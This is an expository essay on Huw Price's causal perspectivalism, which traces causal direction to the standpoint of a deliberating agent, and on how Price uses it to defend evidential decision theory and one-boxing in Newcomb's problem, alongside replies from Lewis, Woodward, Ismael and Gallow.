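# Huw Price's causal perspectivalism and evidential decision theory

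## The two puzzles: the direction of causation and Newcomb's problem

Causal perspectivalism is the view that the difference between cause and effect depends on the standpoint of an agent who is deciding what to do. Its main proponent is the Australian philosopher Huw Price. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, given the evidence that performing it would provide about outcomes. Under its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act expected to cause the best outcomes. Causal perspectivalism belongs to metaphysics, and EDT and CDT belong to the theory of choice. Price has worked in both areas since the 1980s, and uses an account of where causal direction comes from to defend evidential reasoning about what to do.

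Price studied mathematics before philosophy, directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney, and held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge until 2020. According to Price's list of publications, the main papers begin with *Against Causal Decision Theory* (1986) and *Agency and Probabilistic Causality* (1991). Price then wrote *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993) with Peter Menzies, and *Causal Perspectivalism* (2007), which gave the view its name. *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, a handbook chapter with Brad Weslake, dates from 2009 (2010 in Price's list). The fullest treatment of decision theory is *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, which was a preprint in 2011 and appeared in the *Philosophical Review* in 2012. With Yang Liu, Price later wrote *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* and *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and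 Prediction* (both 2018) and *Heart of DARCness* (2019).

### Why causes come first

Causes normally come before their effects. A stone leaves the hand, and then the window breaks. It is hard to say what in physics this order rests on, because fundamental physics, as Price and Weslake say, appears to be time-symmetric. If the laws permit a process to run in one temporal direction, they permit it to run in the other as well. For example, the motions of the planets in a film still obey Newton's laws when the film is played backwards. Cause and effect have no such symmetry, since the breaking of the window did not cause the throw.

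Bertrand Russell used this mismatch to attack the notion of causation itself. In *On the Notion of Cause*, a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, Russell (1912) called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age", which survives, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly suppose it to do no harm. Russell formulated the law as the claim that for any event there is a second event and an interval of time such that, whenever the first occurs, the second follows after that interval. Russell thought that no developed science uses anything of the kind. If someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake may wreck the machine before the ticket comes out, so the penny alone does not guarantee the ticket. One can rule out earthquakes by including the surroundings in the cause. But the more one includes, the less likely the whole combination is to occur again, so a law about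 what follows it has almost nothing to apply to.

Astronomers use equations instead. Given the positions of a set of gravitating bodies at two instants, the equations fix their positions at any other instant, earlier or later. Russell found nothing in such a system that could be called a cause or an effect, because "there is merely a formula". The future determines the past in exactly the same sense as the past determines the future, since "determine" means only that one set of quantities is a function of another.

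In ordinary life, however, causes seem to determine their effects but not the reverse. Many different things can kill a man, so his death seems to leave its cause open, while each possible cause seems to settle that he dies. Russell attributed this asymmetry to describing only the effect loosely. If the cause is instead described as drinking a dose of arsenic, and the effect as the whole state of the world five minutes later, the asymmetry reverses, because the one cause could have many different effects.

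Some physicists have talked in the same way. Price and Weslake quote Stephen Hawking, who held that if one state of the universe evolves into another under deterministic laws, one could as well say that the later state caused the earlier. In practice, though, physicists do not reason like this. Price and Weslake give the example of a photon, a particle of light, that travels from a distant source through two polarizers, filters that respond to the direction in which light vibrates. Physicists find it natural that the photon's state between the polarizers depends on how the first is turned, but very odd that it might depend in a similar way on the second, which the photon has yet to reach. Textbook quantum mechanics matches this intuition, since it assigns the photon a state that reflects the first polarizer but not the second. If the underlying laws favour neither direction, this asymmetry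 must have some other source, and writing it into the description does not identify that source.

Russell considered the obvious objection, that people can affect the future but not the past, and thought it empty. He argued that an effect is by definition later than its cause, so the past cannot contain effects of present wishes. He attributed the rest of the apparent difference to people remembering the past but not the future. When people do know the future, as with a coming eclipse, wishing it different is as useless as wishing the past different.

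Price returned to this passage in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, in November 2012, a few days before the address's centenary. Price thinks Russell was right to look for the asymmetry in us but wrong to settle on memory. Most of the past lies outside anyone's memory, and people can know parts of the future without remembering them, so memory does not divide time in the right place. Appealing to definition does not help either. Suppose that a lottery draw took place yesterday and a ticket-holder has not yet heard the result. It seems absurd for the ticket-holder to do something now to ensure that their ticket was drawn. Russell is free to reserve the word "effect" for later events, but that does not explain why it never makes sense to act for the sake of an earlier event.

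David Hume defined causes as the earlier members of suitable pairs of events long before Russell, and Price and Weslake raise the same lottery objection against him. They also object that his definition makes retrocausality, where an effect comes before its cause, a contradiction. Yet people seem able to tell coherent stories about time travel, and some physicists have taken such possibilities seriously. An account of causal direction should explain why effects usually come after their causes without making this true by definition in every case.

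Russell's position faced a different challenge in 1979, when the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that nobody who wants to act well can do without causes. One of her examples, which Price retells, is a letter from a life insurer whose customers lived longer on average than other people, although buying a policy did not make them live longer. Cartwright held that the difference between an effective strategy and an ineffective one depends on causal laws "and on nothing weaker". The philosopher Hartry Field judged that reconciling this point with Russell's is probably the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. Price would call it one of two central problems, the other being the direction of causation in time. By 1979 decision theorists had already spent a decade on a purer example, Newcomb's problem, in which an act is a good sign of a result but, by ordinary standards, does nothing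 to bring it about.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In Price's version, God offers an agent the contents of an opaque box. The agent may also take $1,000 from a transparent box beside it. Satan chose what to put in the opaque box based on his prediction of the agent's choice. He put in $1,000,000 if he predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000, and nothing if he predicted that the agent would take it. His predictions are right about 99% of the time. To one-box is to take only the opaque box, and to two-box is to take both.

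| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Since Satan has already acted, the agent is in one column or the other, and it seems foolish to give up $1,000. But nearly everyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who two-boxes gets $1,000. Nozick presented this as a conflict between the principle of choosing an option that is better whatever the state of the world and the principle of maximising expected utility. Later writers often treat it as a dispute about which probabilities to use in calculating expected utility.

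An expected utility is a weighted average. One takes each outcome an act might have, multiplies its value by a probability, and adds up the results. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent performs the act:

V(A) = Σ V(O) × P_evidential(O | A)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and the probability measures how strongly the act A is evidence for O. With Satan's 99% record the sums are short:

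V(one-boxing) = ($0 × 0.01) + ($1,000,000 × 0.99) = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = ($1,000 × 0.99) + ($1,001,000 × 0.01) = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin. CDT keeps the shape of the formula and changes the weights:

U(A) = Σ V(O) × P_causal(O | A)

Here the probability reflects the agent's judgement of what the act can bring about. It differs from the plain probability of O only where O depends causally on A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested this kind of calculation in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in work published in 1978.

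If choosing has no causal influence on what is in the box, then the causal probability that the box is empty, α, is the same for both acts.

U(one-boxing) = $1,000,000 × (1 − α)

U(two-boxing) = ($1,000 × α) + ($1,001,000 × (1 − α)) = $1,000 + U(one-boxing)

On this calculation, two-boxing leads by $1,000 whatever the value of α and however good the predictor. If the agent thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If the agent is 99% sure that the box is empty, the figures are $10,000 and $11,000.

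EDT's recommendation does depend on the predictor's skill, but very little skill is needed for it to recommend one-boxing. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the American philosopher David Lewis shows that the million must be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by a margin of over 0.001. A predictor who is equally reliable about both sorts of chooser meets this condition by being right slightly more than 50.05% of the time. The two theories therefore conflict even when the predictor is far from infallible, although the intuitive pull of one-boxing surely does depend on near-infallibility.

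People tend to find the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but they disagree about what it is. Nozick reported that his friends and students "seem to divide almost evenly", with each half thinking the other silly. When Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, readers who wrote in favoured one-boxing by five to two, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Newcomb was also a one-boxer. Professional philosophers lean towards two-boxing, by 39.0% to 31.2% in a 2020 survey reported on the *Newcomb's problem* page of Kris Yotam's wiki.

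Lewis was a committed two-boxer but thought the argument between the two camps was "a standoff". One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Two-boxers answer that they never had the chance. There was no million in the box when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who choose irrationally. Lewis asked whether the two camps could at least agree on the principle behind this answer, that a good enough predictor can always arrange for irrational people to prosper, and concluded that they could not. If a predictor convincingly announces a large reward for a certain choice, that choice becomes excellent news, so EDT counts it as rational. For an evidentialist, then, nobody can knowingly collect a large reward for irrationality. The taunt seems decisive to one side and worthless to the other. In another paper of the same year, which Price quotes,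 Lewis called the whole debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

### Where the questions meet

Newcomb's problem and yesterday's lottery have much the same form. In both, the event the agent cares about has already happened or failed to happen, and the question is whether it could make sense to act for its sake. The ticket-holder is not tempted to do so, because they know of no present act that would even be a sign of having won. In Newcomb's problem, however, taking only one box is a sign that the opaque box contains the large prize.

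A two-boxer will say that taking one box does not cause the money to be there. Price and Weslake observe that this is open to the same reply as Russell's definition. If that is what "cause" means, what is wrong with acting for an end that is not an effect of one's action? A successful defence of two-boxing would be much the same as an explanation of why people deliberate about the future and not the past. Price and Weslake take Lewis's remarks as a sign that two-boxers themselves accept that they have no such defence. This reads a good deal into the remarks, because Lewis admitted to having nothing that would move a one-boxer, and a person can have a reason for two-boxing without being able to persuade a one-boxer.

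Price's own view of causation gives defenders of CDT more to explain. Causal decision theorists start from facts about what does and does not depend causally on the act. In the sums above, α was the same for both acts only because choosing was assumed to have no causal influence on the box. If the distinction between cause and effect comes from the standpoint of a deliberating agent, the agent can't simply take that assumption as given before deliberating. Defenders of CDT have to explain how deliberation gives rise to the distinction, and whether the resulting distinction would put Satan's prediction beyond the agent's influence.

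## How causal direction is traced to the deliberating agent

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that the general difference between cause and effect arises "from the situation when we are deliberating", and Price has spent much of his career developing this remark into a theory. Jenann Ismael (2015) explains Ramsey's idea in *How do causes depend on us?* To work out what an act would lead to, people suppose that they perform it and ask what else would then be true. The supposition changes their beliefs about the future but not about the past. So effects seem to come after causes because of how people think through their options.

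### Causation and colour

Price first set out the view in full in a 1993 paper with Peter Menzies. On their account, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. They called this the agency theory of causation and compared it with a familiar theory of colour, on which an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. Philosophers call qualities like colour secondary because explaining them involves a human response. For colour, that response is a visual experience, which Menzies and Price replaced with action in their account of causation because people act on the world as well as observe it.

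One objection is that the definition is circular, because to bring something about is to cause it. Menzies and Price replied that people can grasp "bringing about" from their own experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, which everyone has from an early age, just as a learner can pick up "looks red" from samples without already having any colour concept. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price still thinks that this reply works for how people acquire the concept. It would not help explain what a world must contain for there to be causation in it, since agency is itself a kind of causation.

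Price now prefers to give up the definition and ask why creatures like us came to think in causal terms. A theorist can use causal language to answer this question, as long as the creatures did not already need causal concepts to start thinking that way. Our ancestors had to be agents, but they did not have to think of themselves as such.

Another objection is that the theory makes causation too human, since it seems to imply that nothing caused anything before there were agents. The comparison with colour helps here. Someone who accepts the theory of colour doesn't have to say that sunsets were colourless before animals had eyes, because we apply our present standards to the distant past, and by those standards the sunsets were red.

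Earthquakes are harder to explain in terms of agency, because movements of continental plates cause them and nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price proposed that such cases resemble, in their intrinsic and non-causal features, other cases that agents can control, such as a seismologist's model. James Woodward, whose *Making Things Happen* (2003) is the best-known account of causation in terms of manipulation, objected that small models often fail to scale up. A model may look like the real plates but leave out processes that matter only at the size of a continent. To resemble the plates in the right way, it must have the same causal processes, so the explanation relies on the notion of cause it was meant to explain.

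Price replies that Woodward also believes in causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, and that the agency theory can justify this belief in whatever way Woodward does. This seems a fair defence of Price's current position. It is a weaker defence of the 1993 paper, which was meant to explain causation in non-causal terms, something Woodward never promised to do.

### A concept like "foreigner"

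Menzies and Price thought that agents with very different powers would still recognise the same causal relations. The only exception they could see was a thinker with no power to act, like the intelligent trees imagined by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Price later changed his position, arguing in *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), the preprint of the 2007 chapter, that causal concepts are perspectival, meaning that creatures in a different situation would apply the same concepts to different things.

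Price models causal direction on the word "foreigner". People on the two sides of a border mean the same thing by the word, but each group applies it to the other, and neither is mistaken. Foreigners are real. One can count them, study where they live, and be wrong about whether a particular person is one. But travellers who find that the locals call them foreigners learn that being foreign is less objective than it seemed at home.

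In Price's account of causation, the deliberator's situation plays the role that nationality plays for "foreigner". A deliberator is anyone who is deciding what to do. They treat some matters as open, to be settled by the decision. They take themselves to control some of these directly, such as whether they flip a switch, and others indirectly, such as whether the light comes on. They treat everything else as fixed for the purposes of the decision, including whatever they already know and whatever they could in principle find out before choosing.

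Price argues that knowable facts must count as fixed because nobody can coherently use the same fact both as information for a decision and as something for the decision to settle. A person who thinks it is still up to them whether to go to a party cannot also claim to know already that they will go. In Price's phrase, "control trumps a claim to knowledge". On this view, acting fixes something that was not yet fixed. It is disputed whether agents really cannot predict their own choices.

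This description mentions only what the agent can know before choosing, not the past or the future, and "before" refers to the agent's own sense of time. Humans have memories and records of the past but can only make inferences about the future, so for them the past falls largely on the fixed side. Ismael traces this difference to entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out. In our part of the universe, entropy increases towards what we call the future, and memories and records depend on that increase.

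Price then imagines a region of the universe where entropy increases in the other direction. Intelligent creatures there would probably have a sense of time opposite to ours. They would remember events we call future, treat them as fixed, and make plans about events we call past. Where we say that A causes B, they would say that B causes A. They would also reverse our intuition about the photon between two polarizers and find it natural that its state depends on the polarizer we say it has yet to reach.

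Price claims that the creatures' point of view would be as valid as ours, and that this is enough to show that causal direction depends on perspective even if no such creatures exist. His argument depends mainly on the first claim. If physics favours neither direction, it is hard to see what the creatures would be getting wrong, but someone who thinks there is more to causal direction than basic physics will want further argument before accepting this.

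Price admits that readers often find this example too close to science fiction. A more everyday example is a patient who dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but nobody says the stranger's absence caused the death. Woodward attributes this to what people count as a serious possibility, which depends partly on their interests. In Price's terms, we normally treat the behaviour of distant strangers as fixed. This example has no bearing on which way causation runs, but it shows that perspective affects which causes people pick out.

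### Why people do not act for the sake of the past

The example of the reversed creatures shows at most that causal direction could depend on agents. Price and Weslake try to show that accounts which leave agents out cannot explain causal direction. They hold every account to a practical relevance constraint, which requires it to explain why people act for the sake of future ends and not past ones. Hume's definition of causes as the earlier members of suitable pairs of events does not meet this constraint, as the example of yesterday's lottery showed.

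Their own explanation begins with beliefs of the form "either I do not do A, or O happens". Someone in front of a light switch may believe that either they will not flip it or the light will come on. They have not decided whether to flip it and don't yet know whether the light will be on, but if they learned that one half of this belief was false, they would infer the other half. Such beliefs are very common when O comes after A, but rare, and perhaps nonexistent, when O comes before A.

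This asymmetry concerns only what people believe about the actual world. The belief about the switch is not about causes, or about what would have happened if things had been different. If deliberation can explain the asymmetry, we may be able to explain causal direction without assuming that direction in advance.

Price and Weslake first check that deliberation is needed. Suppose that someone finds a silver medallion in the sand and believes that either it does not bear the tiny inscription "CG 1753" or this beach is the last resting place of Captain Greybeard. There is nothing odd about this belief, even though its second half concerns something that happened long before the medallion was found. People, including detectives, routinely reason from small present traces to large past events.

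The belief loses its support once the inscription is up to the finder. Anyone with an engraving tool can put "CG 1753" on a medallion, but an inscription that the finder has just made is no evidence about Captain Greybeard, because the finder's own decision immediately precedes the inscription and explains it. This removes the inscription's usual connection with the eighteenth century. Its connections with the future remain, because no decision intervenes on that side, so a newly engraved medallion may still fool a museum as the finder hopes.

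People deliberate shortly before they act, never afterwards. Price and Weslake trace the whole asymmetry of causation to this fact. Their account also improves on the earlier reply to the charge of circularity, because they can describe deliberation in terms of what the agent knows and believes, without causal notions.

The explanation leaves room for exceptions. In one of Price and Weslake's examples, a traveller at Aleppo airport has a ticket to Damascus and knows that they will meet Death at noon, wherever they are. Death refuses to fly and has already set out by road for one city or the other. While still free to choose, the traveller can therefore believe that either they will stay in Aleppo or Death is already on his way to Damascus. In this case, it seems to make some sense to act for the sake of the past. Price and Weslake regard this as an advantage, since they wanted an account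 in which retrocausality is unusual but not contradictory.

This also limits what the medallion example can prove. A decision breaks the link between an act and the past only when the past does not already contain good evidence of how the agent will decide. The engraver's case meets this condition, but Newcomb's problem does not, because Satan based his prediction on such evidence.

### The low-entropy beginning

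On the main rival account, causal direction comes from the history of the universe. Ludwig Boltzmann explained the growth of entropy by arguing that, for almost any state a system might be in, far more of its possible microscopic arrangements lead to higher entropy than to lower. But his teacher Josef Loschmidt noticed that the same argument applies backwards in time, which implies that entropy was also higher in the past. To avoid this conclusion, physicists also assume that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy, an assumption that the philosopher David Albert calls the Past Hypothesis.

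Albert, Barry Loewer and (at one time) Douglas Kutach have used this assumption to explain why causes come before their effects. Since every possible history must start from the same special beginning, a small change here and now can be accompanied by large differences in the future, but not by noticeable differences in the past. Loewer compares the possible histories to a tree, with a single trunk in the past and many branches in the future.

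Price and Weslake begin with a counterexample from the philosopher Mathias Frisch. A gas starts out entirely in either the left or the right half of a container, then spreads through both. The two histories may end in states that differ only in tiny, local ways. If so, on the rival account, a tiny change in the present could make it the case that the gas had started on the other side.

Their own objection uses a time-reversed version of the Past Hypothesis. If God announced that the universe must end in some very special state fifteen billion years from now, people would not conclude that planning for next week was pointless. If a constraint on the distant future would not stop us from affecting the near future, then by symmetry a constraint on the distant past cannot be what stops us from affecting the near past.

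The rival can answer this argument. We would hear God's announcement in a world that also began in a low-entropy state, and such a world is full of records of the past. A special final state billions of years away would not fill the present with records of next week. So the initial and final constraints are not equivalent for people in our position. However, this answer brings the rival closer to Price, since records matter here for what they let a deliberator know.

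Price and Weslake concede that the universe's low-entropy beginning may be needed to explain why there are deliberators oriented in time as we are, but they deny that this makes it part of what causal direction is. It may equally be needed to explain why there are creatures who tell left from right, and nobody thinks it is part of what "left" means.

A more recent version of the rival account avoids talk of trees. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* argues that, given a low-entropy beginning, the present large-scale state of the world screens off the past, so that once this state is taken into account, an intervention now has no further correlation with earlier events but is still correlated with later ones. On this account, the asymmetry is objective but appears only when the world is described at a large scale. Price and Weslake count such a restriction against any account based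 on entropy, because people distinguish cause from effect just as readily for a single photon. A defender of the rival account could reply that people are wrong to do so.

In *The two thermodynamic roots of causation*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli combines the two approaches. He traces the direction of causation solely to the growth of entropy, but thinks the crucial link between them is the deliberating subject, which could not physically function without entropy growth. Price continues to insist on the agent's role, arguing in a 2024 commentary that Ismael's more recent work still has not explained why we cannot affect the past, and that the explanation requires the time-asymmetry of agents themselves.

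### Whether the direction is objective

Woodward's general complaint, as Price quotes it, is that agency theories are subjective. On these theories, we project our own attitudes onto the world, and Woodward asks why evolution would favour this. If the world contains only correlations, it seems "wasteful and gratuitous" for animals to distinguish some of them as causal.

Price answers by comparing causal concepts to the words "here" and "now". A complete map of the world would not contain these words, but a traveller cannot use a map without knowing which point on it is here. Agents also occupy a position, so they need concepts tied to it. This is a good reply to the charge of waste, but Woodward was asking about the difference between causation and mere correlation. The example of the reversed creatures is narrower, because they disagree with us about which of two connected events is the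 cause but may well agree about which events are connected. Price allows for this when he says that different agents would pick out different relations "or the same relation in the opposite direction, at least". In Newcomb's problem, most people doubt that the choice and the money are causally connected at all, so an argument about direction alone does not settle it.

Price also makes the opposite charge, that Woodward's realism leads to scepticism. Imagine a distant region that we can reach only through two wormholes, which are shortcuts through space and time. If we send two matching clocks through, one by each wormhole, they come out running in opposite directions. What a visitor could bring about there would depend on which wormhole they had used. Someone who insists that causation in the region has one true direction seems unable to say how anyone could discover it. Supporters of the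 entropy account could at least check which way entropy increases there.

Woodward describes an experimenter who freely chooses to give patients a drug. The drug does nothing, but the patients recover because they believe in it. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even though the experimenter chose freely and the drug is not the cause. Woodward concludes that a causal test needs an intervention, a change to one thing that can affect another only through the first. Price concedes this, and compares it to learning that shop lighting can mislead us about the colour of a tie. People begin by trusting what their own actions seem to show, and later learn when to correct it.

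Ismael accepts most of Price's story about where causal thinking comes from, but thinks "foreigner" is the wrong model for "cause". A concept can depend on its users in several ways. Some words, like "here", obviously change their reference depending on who is speaking. Other claims contain a hidden reference to the speaker's situation, as when someone says a town is far away. We have still other concepts only because of our needs and abilities, although what they describe does not involve us. Ismael puts "cause" in this last group.

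The example of the reversed creatures doesn't settle the matter, because it can be described in two ways. Perhaps "cause" means whatever plays a certain role in the deliberation of the creature using the word, in which case causation runs the other way for them. Or perhaps it means whatever plays that role for us, in which case they are using our word for something else. Ismael compares the example to Hilary Putnam's story of a planet where a different chemical fills the lakes and quenches thirst. Most philosophers say that this liquid is not water, whatever the inhabitants call it. When Ismael tried Price's example on students and friends, they disagreed, and many had no clear opinion. Anyone who can use the word "foreigner" knows that who counts as one changes across a border, but people use "cause" competently without any idea that what counts as a cause might also depend on the speaker's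 position.

Ismael thinks simultaneity is a better comparison. In Einstein's theory of relativity, two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another. This was a discovery about the world, not about what people had meant by "at the same time". The computer scientist Judea Pearl's models suggest how causation could be similar. The modeller chooses which variables to set from outside and which to let the model determine, and this choice gives the model its direction. People usually set the earlier variables because that is useful for planning, but the mathematics also works if they set the later ones.

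This disagreement is smaller than it may look. Price writes in his abstract that the dependence on a viewpoint often goes unrecognised until science reveals it, so he does not need ordinary speakers to know about it. Ismael agrees that the direction of causation is not part of the mind-independent world. But Price can no longer assume that the reversed creatures apply the same concept as we do, which makes the comparison with foreigners less neat.

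DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, argues that Price's positive case rests on an unacceptable premise. Building on Woodward, DeWitt defends the view that human concerns and practices help us identify causes, but that the causal relation itself is objective and independent of any agent's perspective. DeWitt thinks Ismael's position is compatible with this view. If so, a defender of CDT could accept that causal thinking began with deliberation and still be a realist about causes.

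Even if Price is right, causation need not be peculiarly human. Researchers have developed a physical model of a non-human agent that obeys the known laws of physics and, they say, has the mixture of knowledge, ignorance and practical ability that Price requires for a causal viewpoint. They argue that agents under the same constraints will share a causal perspective, whatever they are made of. On this reading, a machine and a person who can find out the same things before acting, and control the same things, should agree about what causes what. Price's reversed creatures disagree with us because they can find out different things.

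## From causal perspectivalism to one-boxing

Causal perspectivalism does not by itself favour EDT. Someone could agree that the difference between cause and effect reflects a deliberator's standpoint and still take both boxes. When people ask what would happen if they acted differently, they usually hold the past fixed. Price and Weslake suggest that this habit is a piece of "folk physics", which our ancestors acquired because it nearly always serves deliberators well. A defender of CDT can accept that origin and still rely on the habit, treating the contents of the box as settled and taking the extra $1,000.

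To reach one-boxing, Price needs further claims about choice. One is that anyone who thinks causation should guide choice must explain why. Another is that the explanation has to begin with evidence, so a rational agent follows the evidence when it conflicts with their causal beliefs.

### Why causes should guide choices

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B. They call the first view objectivism and the second subjectivism. Defenders of CDT, or causalists, usually assume objectivism, and so have to explain why an agent should care about this objective relation. This is the practical relevance constraint applied to the theory of choice.

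Lewis told philosophers who treat chances as basic features of the world to "play fair" in naming their "whatnots". He meant that they should not call something chance until they had shown how knowledge of it could constrain reasonable degrees of belief. Price adapts this demand to causation. He asks philosophers to show how knowledge of whatever they call causation could constrain rational deliberation.

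Price and Weslake add that two-boxers have more to explain than one-boxers. Both camps must explain why even purely evidential reasoning almost always favours acting for later ends rather than earlier ones. Two-boxers must also explain why judgements about what would have happened show the same asymmetry, and why those judgements should take precedence over evidence. They can easily answer the first of these extra questions by appealing to folk physics, but that doesn't answer the second.

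Causalists have since gone beyond the blunt appeal to intuition that Price and Weslake found in 2009. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bacon (2022), who shows that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, which Bacon takes to be the basic guide to action, and Nielsen (2024), who shows that only CDT respects the value of information. An evidentialist can still question these standards.

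### A bet against a crystal ball

In the 2012 paper, Price begins with chance, because here Lewis himself sided with evidence. God offers a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 for a correct bet on Heads and $50 for a correct bet on Tails. At even odds these bets are worth $50 and $25. Satan then reports, from a reliable crystal ball, that the coin lands Tails in about 99% of the tosses on which the agent bets. Price calls this the Chewcomb problem, short for "chancy Newcomb". With Satan's figures, the values are:

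Bet Heads: $100 × 0.01 = $1

Bet Tails: $50 × 0.99 = $49.50

The coin is still fair, so the agent has to decide whether to go by the chances or by the crystal ball. Lewis's Principal Principle covers the ordinary case. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A is x, and let E be the agent's other evidence. If C gives a reasonable person's initial degrees of belief, or credences, then:

C(A | X and E) = x

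Someone who knows that a coin is fair should therefore be 50% confident of Heads. But Lewis required E to be "admissible", which rules out direct news of the outcome, such as a crystal ball might give. A person with inadmissible evidence should follow it. Lewis thought it an "obvious blunder" to stay at 50% after learning that a fair coin would land Heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses. So in Chewcomb, Lewis should bet on Tails.

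Price then lets the agent decline to bet. Nobody has a reason to refuse free money, so the new option should make no difference. However, it brings out that Satan's information is conditional: Tails is 99% likely if the agent bets. In Lewis's version of CDT, the agent averages over hypotheses about what does and does not depend on the act:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

Here the hypotheses K are, roughly, that the coin lands Heads and that it lands Tails. Lewis insisted on weighting them by the agent's unconditional credences, because weighting them by their probability given the act would turn CDT back into EDT. According to Price, the only unconditional credence available is 50%, so CDT recommends Heads. This leaves Lewis with three policies, each of which has a drawback.

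| Bet if declining is impossible | Bet if declining is possible | Cost to Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Ignores inadmissible evidence |
| Tails | Heads | Changes bets because of an option nobody wants |
| Tails | Tails | Conflicts with CDT |

Lewis knew that foreknowledge of chance events posed a problem for decision theory, but he set such cases aside as extraordinary and said he had "no firm views" about them. Price replies that this protects CDT only by not applying it to those cases, and that Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too.

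The trilemma depends on the figure of 50%, however, which a causalist can dispute. Suppose the agent has credence p that they will bet. Their credence in Heads is then 0.01p + 0.5(1 − p), and Lewis's formula favours Tails once p is above about 34%. A sensible agent offered a free bet will be far more confident than that. Price can resist this only by making the disputed claim that deliberating agents have no credences about their own choices.

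In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow gives causalists a more general reply. In one example, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on Heads, but an oracle who knows the future announces Tails. Causalists who use the chance of Heads to value the bet will put it at $25 and recommend it, although the agent knows it will lose. Gallow's remedy is to hold fixed everything that does not depend causally on the choice, including how the coin lands. The bet is then worth −$50, and CDT recommends refusing it. People already hold the coin's landing fixed in this way when they tell someone who refused to bet on a coin that landed Heads, "you would have won". A causalist can therefore take an oracle's word into account without becoming a subjectivist about causation.

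Price has another version of the game in which this remedy does not help the evidentialist. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands Tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands Heads. A transparent box holds $1,000. Satan's crystal ball shows Tails in 99% of the cases where people take one box and Heads in 99% of those where they take both. The payoffs and probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but nobody has filled the opaque box yet.

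Gallow's principles favour taking both boxes here, if the toss does not depend on the choice. Gallow describes a similar case in which an oracle announces that whichever Christmas gift the agent puts a sticker on contains the toy they want. Putting the sticker on their own gift gives the agent reason to believe they have the toy, but Santa has already wrapped the gift. Gallow thinks we mistake control over what to believe for control over the world. A friend who could see inside the gifts would see no point in paying for the sticker. This diagnosis works only if the agent has no influence over the gifts, and Price goes on to dispute assumptions of that kind.

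### Causation as an expert

Ned Hall thinks Lewis did not need to make an exception for crystal balls. He compares chance to an expert whose opinions we trust completely. The expert is skilled at judging how evidence bears on a question, rather than at knowing many facts. Such an expert would take Satan's report into account and say that Tails was very likely. So on Hall's view no evidence is inadmissible and crystal balls lead to strange chances, though he and Lewis would still place the same bets.

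Price treats causation in the same way and calls the result EviCausalism. It concerns agentive conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of outcomes given an act, as judged by the agent who is deciding whether to perform it. On this proposal:

B depends causally on A just in case an expert agent deciding on A would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B).

The expert is working out the expected value of A and cares whether B happens. Ordinary agents can misjudge evidence, so not everything that seems to them to depend on their acts really does.

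In the version with the midnight toss, an expert would consider Tails more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The toss therefore depends causally on the choice. Price argues that Hall's view of chance nearly implies this conclusion, if causes raise the chances of their effects. Price applies the same reasoning to the strong form of the original Newcomb problem, where the correlation between choice and prediction would hold even if a random device made the choice. The agent then influences a prediction that Satan has already made, which is retrocausality.

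Price sums up the relation between the two theories as CDT = EDT + CP, where CP is the principle that causal beliefs should guide an agent's agentive conditional probabilities. It corresponds to the Principal Principle, by which beliefs about chance guide credences. Causal beliefs are then a convenient way of storing advice about evidence. Price compares them to a programming language like C++, which most programmers find easier than machine code. Most people are bad at reasoning with probabilities, so in ordinary life they do better to ask what causes what.

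The slogan treats EDT as fundamental, which no causalist will accept without argument. Price and Liu later offered a more neutral version, which begins with conditional credences defined by how an agent is disposed to choose and leaves open whether evidence or causal belief should constrain them. This is fairer to causalists, but it also gives no initial support to one-boxing.

Price does not insist on the EviCausalist definition. People may prefer to keep the usual sense of "cause", in which Satan's prediction is not an effect of the agent's choice. CDT then recommends two-boxing in the strong Newcomb problem, and Price says that it is simply wrong there, just as the Principal Principle fails when someone has a crystal ball. Alternatively, they may call the case retrocausal, and CDT will agree with EDT. Both options lead to one-boxing. Price places the philosophers Terry Horgan and Paul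 Horwich, who are both one-boxers, in the middle column of this comparison:

| | No conflict with evidence | Exceptions, where choice follows evidence | Takes priority over evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Hall | Lewis | An imagined hardliner |
| Causation | EviCausalists | Horgan, Horwich | Two-boxers |

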